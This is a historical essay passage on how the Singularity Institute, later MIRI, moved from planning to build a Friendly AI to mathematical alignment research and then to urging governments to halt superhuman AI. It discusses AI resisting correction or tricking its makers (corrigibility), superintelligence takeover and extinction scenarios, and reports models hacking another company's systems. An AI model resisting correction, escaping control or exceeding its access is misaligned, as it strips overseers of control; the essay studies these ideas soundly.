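The early part of this account is well supported. Yudkowsky's exchange with Brown shows that he trusted a superintelligence more than people, and the 2000 plan shows that he treated the AI's goals as a precaution for later stages. *Creating Friendly AI* and the launch of Flare confirm that in 2001 he was worried about the AI's goals but still meant to build it.

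The record suggests that Yudkowsky made one change of strategy for a reason other than safety. In the *Rearguard* post, he credits his 2001 self with dropping the idea of an open-source AI project, and he describes this as the only real change he made to his strategy after admitting that AI could be dangerous. But in the note he added to the plan after the Institute was founded, he attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI and did not mention safety.

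There is less evidence for the change of mind itself. Yudkowsky warns in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is not sure of the order of events, or even of the year, and that people who were there have already corrected him once. In the post he dates his realisation to "late 2002", but in a comment below it he says he changed his mind less than four months after finishing the *Levels* paper. He had announced the draft of that paper in April, so either he finished it well after the draft or he changed his mind by early August.

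Dynamically Linked, another reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, found a message Yudkowsky had written on 9 December 2002 but could not tell whether it came before or after the change. In it, Yudkowsky wished somebody would fund research on raising human intelligence with at least $100 million a year. He said the Institute worked on AI because that alternative was not getting enough attention and computers kept getting faster. He was still worried about time, but the message does not mention stopping.

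The Institute published no code for an AI afterwards, which is consistent with his rule. But in 2004 Emerson said the design was nearly complete, which is hard to reconcile with the "sheer blank wall" Yudkowsky remembered seeing. The policy of waiting is well documented, but the only evidence that Yudkowsky understood the full difficulty all at once in 2002 is his own memory.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

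*Creating Friendly AI* had left open what a Friendly AI should aim at. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as an answer, and in 2008 he was still referring readers to it when they asked what a Friendly AI does. The term means what people would want under better conditions, to the extent that those wishes agree. One reader of the 2008 post, signing as Janos, explained that the AI would consider what people would want to want if they were better informed, knew all the relevant arguments, and were free of weakness of will and any other bad quality they did not wish to have. It would then steer towards what those people had in common.

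On the planet of Dexters and Sinisters, the AI would work out what each party would want if it knew the accident figures. Both would want to drive on the safer side of the road, so the AI would choose that side. The programmers would not have to write down humanity's values or impose their own. This also dealt with the quarrel that had worried Yudkowsky in 2000, because a group that built such an AI would not be seizing control of the future.

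Another commenter, Tim Tyler, asked whose wishes would count, since Luddites and technophiles want different things, as do capitalists and communists. He also asked whether intelligent machines, which people might come to regard as people, would get a say, and worried that tying civilisation to the wishes of biological humans could hold it back. Janos suggested in reply that most disagreement came from culture, character flaws, and lack of information and time, so the differences might shrink a great deal once those were gone. In the driving example, agreement is certain only because Yudkowsky stipulated that both sides wanted the same thing. If some people would still value tradition above freedom after learning every relevant fact, extrapolating their wishes would not settle the dispute.

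Coherent Extrapolated Volition also had a practical problem. It told programmers what to aim for, but it did not formally define "Friendly" or explain how to write the aim as a goal that a machine could follow. A commenter called Caledonian said that he did not expect to see AI code or a working Friendly AI, but that a formal definition was a reasonable minimum.

### The argument for theory before code

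By 2008 Yudkowsky's case for waiting came down to these claims:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals, so making an AI more intelligent will not make it good.
2. Goals that are almost right can be as fatal as goals that are obviously wrong.
3. Nobody gets a second try, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals will not let people correct it.
4. Therefore nobody should write the code until they have an exact theory of how to give the AI the right goals and keep them intact.

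Critics in the discussion under the 2008 post mostly did not dispute the claim about intelligence and goals. Pete, for example, agreed that an AI that wanted only paperclips would be dangerous, but said that nobody smart enough to make an AI would be dumb enough to make one like that. Nick Tarleton answered that accidents happen, and pointed to the Riemann Hypothesis story. Yudkowsky was himself something of a counterexample, since his 1997 goal of finding out what is right was well meant, and by 2008 he thought it would have been lethal. Anyone who holds his old view has to show that moral truths exist and that every possible mind would act on them.

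The claim that a near miss is fatal is more open to dispute. Vladimir Nesov, who took Yudkowsky's side, compared the right goals to a key 150 bits long. Someone who has found the first 100 bits and hurriedly finds ten more cuts the remaining possibilities from about a thousand trillion to about a trillion, but still cannot open the lock. He thought human morality was too complicated for an AI to hit on by luck. Tyler thought outcomes would vary continuously, and that some future AIs might, for instance, keep humans alive out of historical interest. When a supporter replied that there were a thousand ways to lose, Tyler answered that most arrangements of a Boeing 747's parts do not fly, but that this matters little to someone planning a flight.

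Neither comparison settles the question. A key that is almost right is useless, while a slightly blurred photograph of a face is still a picture of that face. Whether human values are more like a key or a photograph depends on what a powerful AI would do with the part it got wrong, and in 2008 nobody could measure that. Yudkowsky's experience inclined him toward the key. In *Ethical Injunctions*, also from 2008, he considered an AI that was already improving itself while its goals were half finished, and said he had seen many ways to get such a design wrong.

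Several readers doubted that a first mistake would leave no chance to recover. One, signing as Pinprick, suggested saving earlier versions of the AI and restoring one if something went wrong. Pete thought people would cut the power or blow the machine up, and that even an AI with a finished plan would need weeks, months or years to destroy the Earth. Brandon Reinhart, who later examined the Institute's accounts, was reminded of the early nuclear researchers who put one brick too many on a pile of radioactive material. Those accidents killed people, but their colleagues survived and learned from them. Yudkowsky denied that anyone could learn from an AI accident in the same way.

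Yudkowsky's denial depends on the AI becoming powerful before anyone notices that its goals are wrong. He had expected such a sudden rise in the 2000 plan, and no saved copy or power switch would help against it. If AI improves slowly instead, its builders can make mistakes with weak systems and correct them, and the case for a complete theory in advance is much weaker. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what a superintelligence would want, but he still largely expected it to arrive suddenly, so his demand for theory relied on the same uncertain picture of recursive self-improvement as the earlier plan to build quickly.

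Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to the conclusion. He thought that people trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would finish second and have no effect on the outcome. Most of the researchers he talked to thought AI safety was nutty, including some who expected superintelligent machines within decades. He would rather the first such machine came from someone who had at least considered the problem and would "only probably" kill everyone. Goertzel, who believed in learning by building, also doubted that theory alone would lead to the big breakthroughs.

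Yudkowsky replied that work on Friendliness is work on AI, with most of the possible designs already ruled out. He said of doing the right thing that "it is the AI", so no one could add it at the end. He thought researchers could see how hard the problem was only if they stopped looking at their rivals. Nesov added that if Legg had a plan with a known 1 per cent chance of success, it would count as a Friendly AI design, and people should use it if they faced a 99.9 per cent chance of doom. But he did not believe anyone could know such a figure without understanding the problem well enough to do far better.

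This is a good reply to people who assume that a modest effort gives a modest chance of success, but it doesn't answer Legg's point about timing. A theory finished after somebody else has built a superintelligence is no use, however exact it is. A later commenter, Kingreaper, suggested that a finished theory might be combined with another group's nearly finished AI, but the other group would have to wait for the theory and be willing to use it.

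Others asked what "exact" could mean. Lara Foster wanted to know who would check Yudkowsky's work if he considered himself the most capable person in the field, and how he could be sure of the hardware. She also thought that anyone who could predict how a self-improving AI would develop could program the finished intelligence directly. Nesov said he wanted the builders to be more than 99 per cent confident, not absolutely certain, knowing that real-world surprises would lower that figure somewhat. He also wanted a proof that the AI would keep its goals through trillions of steps of reasoning, but admitted that nobody had yet stated the problem mathematically.

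Yvain, another commenter, asked why Yudkowsky was not afraid of competitors working at full speed, since planning to study until he was satisfied implied a very low opinion of them. Judging from his own history, Yudkowsky thought that in 2000 he had been about as clever and knowledgeable as a person could be while still charging ahead, and that in 2002 he had been about as capable as someone could be while still trying to build an imprecise Friendly AI. He expected anyone more capable to see the danger and stop, and anyone less capable to waste years on the wrong approach. He called this "the last thread on which our doom now hangs" and admitted that he was generalising from one case.

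A later reader, William Quixote, found this less reassuring than it seemed. He argued that intelligent people differ in how much risk they will take with other people's lives, giving oil executives as an example, and that an intelligent and decent person may work for an institution that pushes them to carry on. If he was right, the Institute could not expect its competitors to stop as Yudkowsky had, and would have to persuade them.

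## The Institute's turn to mathematics and then to warning

When the Singularity Institute moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, it still told the tax authorities that it existed to create an AI. It took eight years to reduce this aim to a last resort, and about ten more to begin campaigning against anyone who attempted it. Timelines gives the wording of its purpose from the tax returns:

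| Tax years | Stated purpose | Place of building an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The whole purpose |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, support research and foster a community of researchers | The first of several aims |
| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, foster research, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technologies | Theory comes first, and building is only implied |
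| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact" through research, publicity and advice, and build one "as necessary" | A last resort |

Looking back in January 2024, MIRI dated its turn to the goal problem to about 2003. It still expected to build the AI itself.

### The Summits and OpenCog

In California, the Institute found richer donors and a bigger audience. Thiel joined its board of advisers in February 2006, and the first Singularity Summit followed in May. By 2011 the Summit drew about 1,000 people a year. Its speakers had included Kurzweil, Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Institute used the event to spread its ideas, raise money and find researchers.

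The Institute came closest to building an AI in these years through OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source attempt at general AI. He started it in 2008, a year after becoming the Institute's director of research. The Institute gave the project a grant, and Novamente, a company that had been developing AI software since 2001, donated its code and designs. Google's summer programme for student programmers supplied eleven interns. The Institute was now paying for AI code while Yudkowsky was arguing that nobody should write any until the theory was finished. It lost interest in OpenCog after Emerson left in early 2009, and Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010.

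By February 2011 the staff were working on many things, some of which had little to do with AI. That month Karnofsky (2011) interviewed several of them for GiveWell, which he had co-founded, and asked for a list of everything the Institute was doing. The first item was Vassar's idea for a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of the academic literature on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition.

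### The strategic plan of 2011

Six months later the Singularity Institute set out three strategies: to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, to attract people and money, and to run itself better. Building an AI was not among them, and the Institute planned no team of programmers. The staff planned to look for researchers at universities and mathematics competitions. If donations grew by $500,000, they would hire two more researchers, offer prizes for solving important problems, and run a summer programme for gifted students. Some of the theoretical work would also wait until Yudkowsky had finished his books on rationality.

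The plan mostly covered the next year or two, so the omission does not prove the Institute had given up the larger aim. In a video from the same year, Yudkowsky said he was supposed to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one, that somebody had to do it, and that "'Someone' is us."

### Karnofsky's critique

The most thorough outside criticism of this programme came in May 2012, when Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. He understood that the Institute planned to build and launch a Friendly AI itself, and his first objection was that this would be extraordinarily dangerous even if the theoretical work went well.

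Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Institute had written a goal for its AI, believed it had an airtight argument that the goal was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people check the argument. If it then switched the AI on, he put the chance of a disaster above 90 per cent. He thought the programmers' values might be catastrophic in some unforeseen way, the formal version of the goal might not match those values, or the AI might have a faulty picture of the world that didn't show until it had already changed its surroundings a great deal. He wrote that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops," and quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, on how cryptographers still found mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

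This objection rests on the Institute's own premise. If a goal that is almost right can kill everyone, a theory not tested by experiment is a weak safeguard. Yudkowsky had answered in 2008 that no experiment with a superintelligence would leave people able to learn from it. Both points can be true, and together they are a reason not to build the AI at all.

Karnofsky preferred AI that worked as a "tool", like Google Maps. It scores the possible routes and shows the user the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" would work out the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate these two steps and leave out the second. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so he thought people should expect advanced AI to do the same. A powerful tool might help solve the goal problem, in which case much of the Institute's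 earlier theory would be useless.

He had heard three replies and rejected them all:

- Some people thought that powerful AI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky thought programmers could run a tool through a set number of improvements and get a better tool at the end.
- Others said that a tool would need to act in order to collect data. He answered that it could recommend what data to collect and let people decide.
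- The third reply was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky doubted that anyone so reckless would slow down to use a theory of Friendliness. He thought security measures would do more good.

His last main objection was that the Institute's work mattered only if AI made a sudden jump to general intelligence. Otherwise, he argued, specialised tools might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be irrelevant. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

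He also doubted that the Institute was competent. Its staff had few impressive achievements, and he saw no good evidence for their belief that they were unusually rational. He had found no public statement by Thiel or Kurzweil endorsing the Institute's specific views, and from their speeches at the Summits he thought they disagreed with it. The Institute had no clear goals for judging its progress. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, and Karnofsky knew of no satisfactory public account of what had happened. He concluded that donors would probably help the Institute's mission more by withholding their money, although he thought there was a reasonable case for giving it some funding.

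### The Institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser had become executive director the previous November, after starting as an intern that April. He read a draft of the article and agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but never properly answered. In the LessWrong discussion below Karnofsky's article, Muehlhauser recalled phoning the Institute's advisers when he took over. Most told him that nobody from the Institute had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky admitted in the same discussion that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

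The Institute conceded much less about tools. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser each published a full reply, and Yudkowsky's dealt only with this question. In a shorter comment under the article, apparently also his, Yudkowsky argued that calling a program a tool does not make its mathematics easier to get right, and that a sufficiently advanced tool that goes wrong is "mostly indistinguishable" from an agent that does. He allowed that there might be some difference in safety between tools and agents.

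Other readers gave more practical reasons for doubt. One pointed out that a tool might produce a plan so complicated that people would follow it without understanding what they were doing. Another, a system administrator, said he automated his own work by writing something that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

Later events support both Karnofsky and the administrator. The first widely used language models were chat programs that answered questions, so powerful tools did come before any superintelligent agent. But companies then let the same models run commands and operate other software. It was easy to separate tools from agents in a program, as Karnofsky had said, but people had strong reasons to turn tools into agents.

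### A new name and a narrower task

In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit. The Institute had already begun to pass its courses on rationality to a new body, the Center for Applied Rationality. In January 2013 the Institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in April Muehlhauser said that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

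Muehlhauser explained that June that the words "as necessary" in the new statement of purpose were a compromise between him and Yudkowsky. He hoped that MIRI would never have to build an AI but wanted to keep the possibility open. Yudkowsky, he wrote, usually talked as though MIRI, or a group very like it, would build one. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky's next task that October was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. So he still hoped for a Friendly AI from MIRI or its allies, but his next job was to explain the problems to mathematicians.

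### The research agenda of 2014

MIRI published its first research agenda, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human ...", in 2014. "Aligning" an AI means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend, and the word gradually replaced "Friendly". Nate Soares, who joined MIRI from Google in 2014 and became its executive director in 2015, explained the reasoning behind the agenda some years later.

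Theories of rational choice usually treat an agent like a chess player, who sits outside a board much simpler than the player and whose thinking nothing on the board can change. A real AI would be inside the world it was reasoning about, much smaller than that world, and able to alter itself. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the study of such systems "embedded agency".

In probability theory, an ideal reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Logic settles whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7, so such a reasoner would give that claim a probability of 0 or 1. A real machine that cannot calculate the digit should assign the claim a probability of about 1 in 10, but no established theory explained why. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) listed this problem, "logical uncertainty", among the difficulties of modelling a large physical world.

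Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed an answer in their 2016 paper "Logical Induction". They imagined a market in which people trade shares in mathematical statements, and each share pays 1 if its statement is true. The price of a share is the reasoner's probability for the statement. The prices are reasonable if no trader with a strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the digits of pi have no pattern that such a trader can find, the price of a share in the statement that a digit is 7 will settle near 0.1. The researchers proved that suitable prices exist and gave a method for calculating them, but the method is much too slow to use.

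**Trust in a successor.** This problem came straight from the old idea of a seed AI. Suppose an AI designs a replacement for itself and will switch it on only after proving that the replacement's conclusions are sound. If both reason from the same axioms, the AI has to prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Write □P for "the system can prove P". Löb showed that

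if the system proves □P → P, then it also proves P.

A consistent system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement. The AI could give its replacement weaker axioms, whose reliability it can prove, but each later version would need weaker axioms than the last, until the AI could prove very little. Nesov had wanted a proof that an AI would keep its goals through trillions of steps, and the theorem is one reason this is hard. By 2018 Soares had found a solution to the original version of the problem but had not yet published it.

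MIRI's researchers studied the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The usual theory recommends betrayal even against an exact copy of oneself. The researchers showed that two programs will cooperate if each is written to cooperate whenever it can prove that the other will. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle in another problem they studied.

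In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had hoped for an AI that would welcome correction. MIRI's researchers now wanted a precise description of an AI that would not resist correction or trick its makers into leaving it alone. They called this property "corrigibility".

Solving all of these problems would not produce a design for an AI. Soares said the purpose was "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten he had been confused, like the best mathematicians of 1700, about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity. By twenty he was no longer confused, because others had worked out clearer concepts since 1700. MIRI hoped to develop similarly clear concepts of "optimization" and "alignment", so that future AI developers, who would presumably be people outside MIRI, would have a clear view of the problem.

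The agenda partly answered Karnofsky's complaint that the Institute had achieved little that outsiders could recognise. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky helped lead, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its technical research. In 2017 it promised $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher it thought outstanding had reviewed "Logical Induction" very favourably. But Soares conceded that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction or MIRI's decision theory, and said they were not supposed to. There was no practical result to settle whether clearer concepts would eventually make AI safer.

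### Research behind closed doors

In 2016 MIRI also published an agenda for work on machine learning, but it put this mostly aside within a year, after two of its researchers left and a third took leave. In 2017 it began a different programme based on building software. Soares described three themes in his update of November 2018:

1. MIRI would look for a new basis for optimisation that people could understand and direct, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments that reduce their errors.
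2. It would try to make parts of an AI's thinking transparent.
3. It would run experiments on alignment problems that were deeper than any that researchers had yet studied in software.

Soares's main worry about gradient descent came from a comparison with evolution. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people use birth control and enjoy video games, because they ended up with goals that had only correlated with reproduction in the past. Training might likewise produce a highly capable AI whose goals matched its makers' intentions only during training. Soares did not think anyone yet had the concepts to prevent this.

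The wish for an AI whose workings people could read dated back to the hand-written modules of the 2000 plan, and MIRI was again hiring programmers. But it was not building a seed AI. Soares wrote that the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures from others any time soon, and that they did not need to match machine learning's speed. MIRI's strategy included an AI only at a later stage. In a 2017 fundraising appeal, it described a "minimal aligned AGI", a system with just enough ability to help end the period in which a careless project could cause human extinction. Whoever built it would need tight security and a thorough understanding of how it worked.

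Soares also announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep new results inside MIRI unless they had decided to release them. He argued that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and took time to explain. He added that researchers at private retreats had reported thinking more freely because they didn't have to ask first whether each idea could help someone build a dangerous AI.

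The last worry depended on what the research turned out to be like. Interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds for a result, makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory, by contrast, helped give rise to modern machine learning, although people can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about it. Soares couldn't tell which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, so he favoured long delays.

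He also listed the drawbacks of secrecy, including fewer outside collaborators, less criticism from other scientists, and donors who could not see what they were paying for. He expected them to be substantial but thought the research would still go faster. Secrecy was a considerable risk for an organisation that Karnofsky had already told lacked feedback, because hardly anyone outside could point out a mistake.

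MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, against a target of about ten. Its fundraiser that December raised $601,120 of a $1 million goal. MIRI's staff gave several possible reasons for the shortfall, including the difficulty of judging research that donors could not read, falling cryptocurrency prices and changes to American tax law. MIRI was not short of money, however. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant up to that time.

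In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, reported "limited progress" in the research that MIRI's leaders had been most excited about. The update also quoted Soares, who said that the research had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They were looking for other plans that might work. Research in the older mathematical style continued, and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced new papers.

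Because MIRI had kept the details private, outsiders could not tell whether the ideas were wrong or the team had run out of time and patience. Five years later, in the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee said a failed research push had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so may have meant a later attempt.

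### The call for a halt

MIRI spent the next two years without a main plan. In late 2021 it published long private arguments between its staff and other safety researchers. It also offered $200,000 for a collection of interactive stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, and another $1 million to make the collection ten times larger. It wanted to test whether training on such material would make language models easier to understand. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect that a general AI would kill everyone, and MIRI's newsletter stopped the following month.

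By the time the newsletter resumed, MIRI had reversed another of its policies. In 2018 Soares had written that its research was not a form of outreach, and that plenty of other people were already trying to influence the field. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its "new top priority is broad public communication and policy change". Its staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

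In its strategy update that January, MIRI had called for the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI beyond the human level until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of careless or malicious users. It would continue to support some technical research, but was less hopeful that this would produce results in time. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend research towards superhuman AI.

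When Roko (2024) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team replied that it had set up a technical governance team and was doing much less alignment research than before. MIRI also did some work in Washington, although its status as a charity limited this. In 2025 the governance team published a research agenda, "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction".

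In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argued that developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose what the systems will end up wanting. Soares had made the same argument from evolution in 2018, but then he had asked engineers to help MIRI work out a better method before the first powerful AI arrived. Now he and Yudkowsky asked governments to stop everyone, including MIRI, from building one.

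MIRI's proposal would postpone the Institute's original goal until it could be made safe, and it gave no date for that. MIRI was not asking people to give up superintelligence for good. Soares had written in 2018 that never building a general AI, and so never realising humanity's potential, would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by one.

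## Could a small team have done it?

In 2000 the Institute expected a handful of people to build a general AI. Now called MIRI, it asks governments to restrain companies that fill buildings with computers. Yudkowsky dropped the original plan because he did not know how to give the AI safe goals, not because he had concluded that the engineering was beyond a small team. Ben Goertzel, who spent more years than Yudkowsky trying to build a general AI and had many more programmers, never concluded that either.

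### Goertzel's attempt

Goertzel and some friends founded the company that became Webmind Inc. in 1997. At its height, about fifty scientists and engineers on four continents worked on its AI. The company failed in late March 2001, along with many other internet start-ups. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) explained what they had built and what remained to be done. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, which for Webmind was the internet. The first version was meant to converse in simple English, learn what people wanted to know, make economic and political predictions from data and news, and adjust its own settings.

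Goertzel's design had something in common with Yudkowsky's. A "mind OS" would handle the basic workings of thought, specialised modules would run on top of it, and general intelligence would emerge from the modules working together. Goertzel thought that, with funding, the first version would take nine to 24 months, and that the program could start rewriting its own source code a couple of years later. He expected it to take years rather than hours to reach superhuman intelligence from there.

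To explain why nobody had done this already, Goertzel cited rough figures from Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur. By Voss's estimate, 80% of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence. Of those who did, 80% thought it was impossible or very distant. Of the rest, 80% worked on narrower projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of those remaining had the wrong ideas. That leaves one researcher in 625, and Voss added that nearly all of these lacked money.

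If the count was right, the field's long record of failure was poor evidence that the task was hard, because hardly anyone had attempted it. Goertzel also thought that a mind needed one coherent design, since each part gets most of its meaning from the others, and that researchers who solved the parts separately would find that they did not fit together. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government programme, had tried to put all the pieces together, and he blamed its failure on the lack of a theory of mind. On this view, a team needed the right theory, which Webmind had, and enough money to live on.

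This is the best argument for the small team, but Voss's figures would be much the same if the problem were extremely difficult, because most researchers would then sensibly work on something else. Anyone who uses the argument also has to assume that he belongs to the last fifth. In the summer of 2001, Goertzel's remaining colleagues formed a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute, and announced that they appeared to be the only group in the world working hard towards a complete digital mind, while Yudkowsky's Institute was launching Flare at about the same time.

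The new nonprofit reported that Webmind Inc. had written 750,000 lines of Java and got "perhaps 3/4 of the way" to a real AI before technical problems slowed it down. The team was starting again with a simpler design and had rebuilt about a third of the core in two months. It wanted $500,000 to support roughly fifteen people for a year, twelve of them in Brazil, and hoped to put a "baby" mind on its website by the end of March 2002.

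No such mind is known to have appeared. Goertzel carried on at Novamente and then with OpenCog, and by about 2010 he was finishing a book whose last chapter described how his latest design would let a robot respond to the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks." Nobody could have known in 2001 that the work was three-quarters done, because nobody had shown that the design he had then would work. In a 2006 talk he put the Singularity ten years away "if we really, really try". Like Yudkowsky's 2010 date, this was conditional on a determined effort, and Goertzel could fairly reply that nobody ever funded one.

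### Learning safety by building

Goertzel also believed that people would learn to make AI safe by building early systems and studying them. He defended this view in an October 2010 essay on what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built an advanced general AI without a proof of its safety would very probably wipe out the human race. He wrote the essay after supporters of the idea left many comments on his blog hoping that OpenCog would fail.

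Goertzel could not find a clear statement of the argument, so he reconstructed it from four premises. The first was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, which he found plausible but not certain. The second was that human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. He disagreed with this one, arguing that human values had already changed greatly and taken many forms without collapsing.

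The third premise was that an AI was fairly likely to undergo a "hard takeoff", improving itself suddenly and uncontrollably. He thought this was possible, but very unlikely before an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. The last premise was that a hard takeoff would end badly unless the AI was provably Friendly. He had no strong opinion on the odds, which he thought would depend on features of the AI that only experiments could identify.

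He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. A proof about a real machine depends on our current understanding of physics, and nobody knew how to define "Friendliness" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he considered closer to provable safety than anything the Institute had published, but it needed far too much computing power to build. MIRI's later work on logical induction had the same problem.

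Goertzel's alternative was to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and assistants for scientists, study their ethics along with their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide what to do next, such as creating a superhuman AI, building an "AGI Nanny" to watch for dangerous technology, or pausing because the risks were too great. He worried more about malicious people misusing early systems than about hard takeoffs. He also argued that delay would lead to deaths, because advanced AI could cure diseases that were killing people every day.

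Some readers were not reassured. One pointed out that society already fails to restrain corporations, governments and political parties that pursue the wrong targets, although none of them is as intelligent as an educated person. Another could not see how Goertzel could accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value and still be puzzled that his project alarmed people. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel agreed that humanity was on a risky course in general, but Goertzel thought advanced AI was its best hope of surviving, while the Institute thought AI was the worst danger.

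AI companies now study safety much as Goertzel suggested, by experimenting on the systems they have. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23 per cent of the gap. Agents running Anthropic's Claude models, working for 800 hours in total, closed 97 per cent.

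The result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. This is a difficulty for Goertzel's method, because lessons from an early system are useful only if they still hold for a more advanced one. But early systems have also had accidents that people could learn from. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in September 2026 that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of the start-up Hugging Face. So far, Goertzel has been right that developers would get warnings before a disaster. The Institute feared an AI strong enough to prevent anyone from acting on the warning, and nobody has tested that.

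### A few insights or a great deal of content

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the more basic question of what intelligence consists of with Robin Hanson, an economist he had known on the Extropian list. Because they disagreed about that, they also disagreed about whether one team could get far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, LessWrong's guide to the exchange, takes its name from "foom", their word for an AI that passes the human level almost at once. The two debated in person in June 2011, and MIRI published the exchange as an e-book in 2013.

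Yudkowsky thought general intelligence depended on a small number of deep insights into how to organise a mind. His evidence was evolution, which had turned an ape's brain into one that could do science through a modest set of changes. An AI missing one of these insights might be almost useless, and a team that added the missing insight might suddenly have an AI far ahead of any rival's. He also thought the AI would need little ready-made human knowledge, because a good enough design could work out or learn what it needed.

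Hanson thought most of a mind's ability came from its content, a vast stock of facts and methods that each help a little. He admired Cyc, Lenat's database of common-sense knowledge, for taking this seriously. Content accumulates slowly and in many places, so he expected AI to advance through the work of many groups. In "Shared AI Wins", a post in his collection with Yudkowsky, he argued that these groups would trade content, because a system that could use other people's content would beat one that had to make everything itself. He thought economic history supported his view, since farming and industry each made growth much faster without any single farm or factory taking over the world.

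If Yudkowsky was right, a team of ten needed the missing insight and a decent computer. If Hanson was right, ten people could contribute something useful but could not build the whole system, any more than they could write an encyclopedia of everything.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later tried to score the debate, judging each man only on what he had said in the collection, to avoid picking out his best or worst predictions. In the discussion that followed, one commenter gave Hanson the point about human content, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people. The same commenter gave Yudkowsky the point about sharing, because developers mostly train each new system afresh and reuse very little of the old ones, which would have surprised Hanson.

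Readers still disagreed about whether the progress had come from a few big ideas. The chief executive of OpenAI had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which seems to fit Hanson's view. Others answered that the Transformer, the network design behind these models, is a simple idea, and that most of the gain since had come from more computing power. Anthropic says that "eureka" moments come years apart, and that in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

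The language models fit neither picture well. Their ability comes from an enormous amount of human content, as Hanson expected, but no industry of module writers had to prepare it for a machine, because millions of people had already written it for one another. A single company could use much of it in one training run. That made it possible for one developer to get ahead, though a developer with ten staff could hardly have done so.

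### What the work has cost

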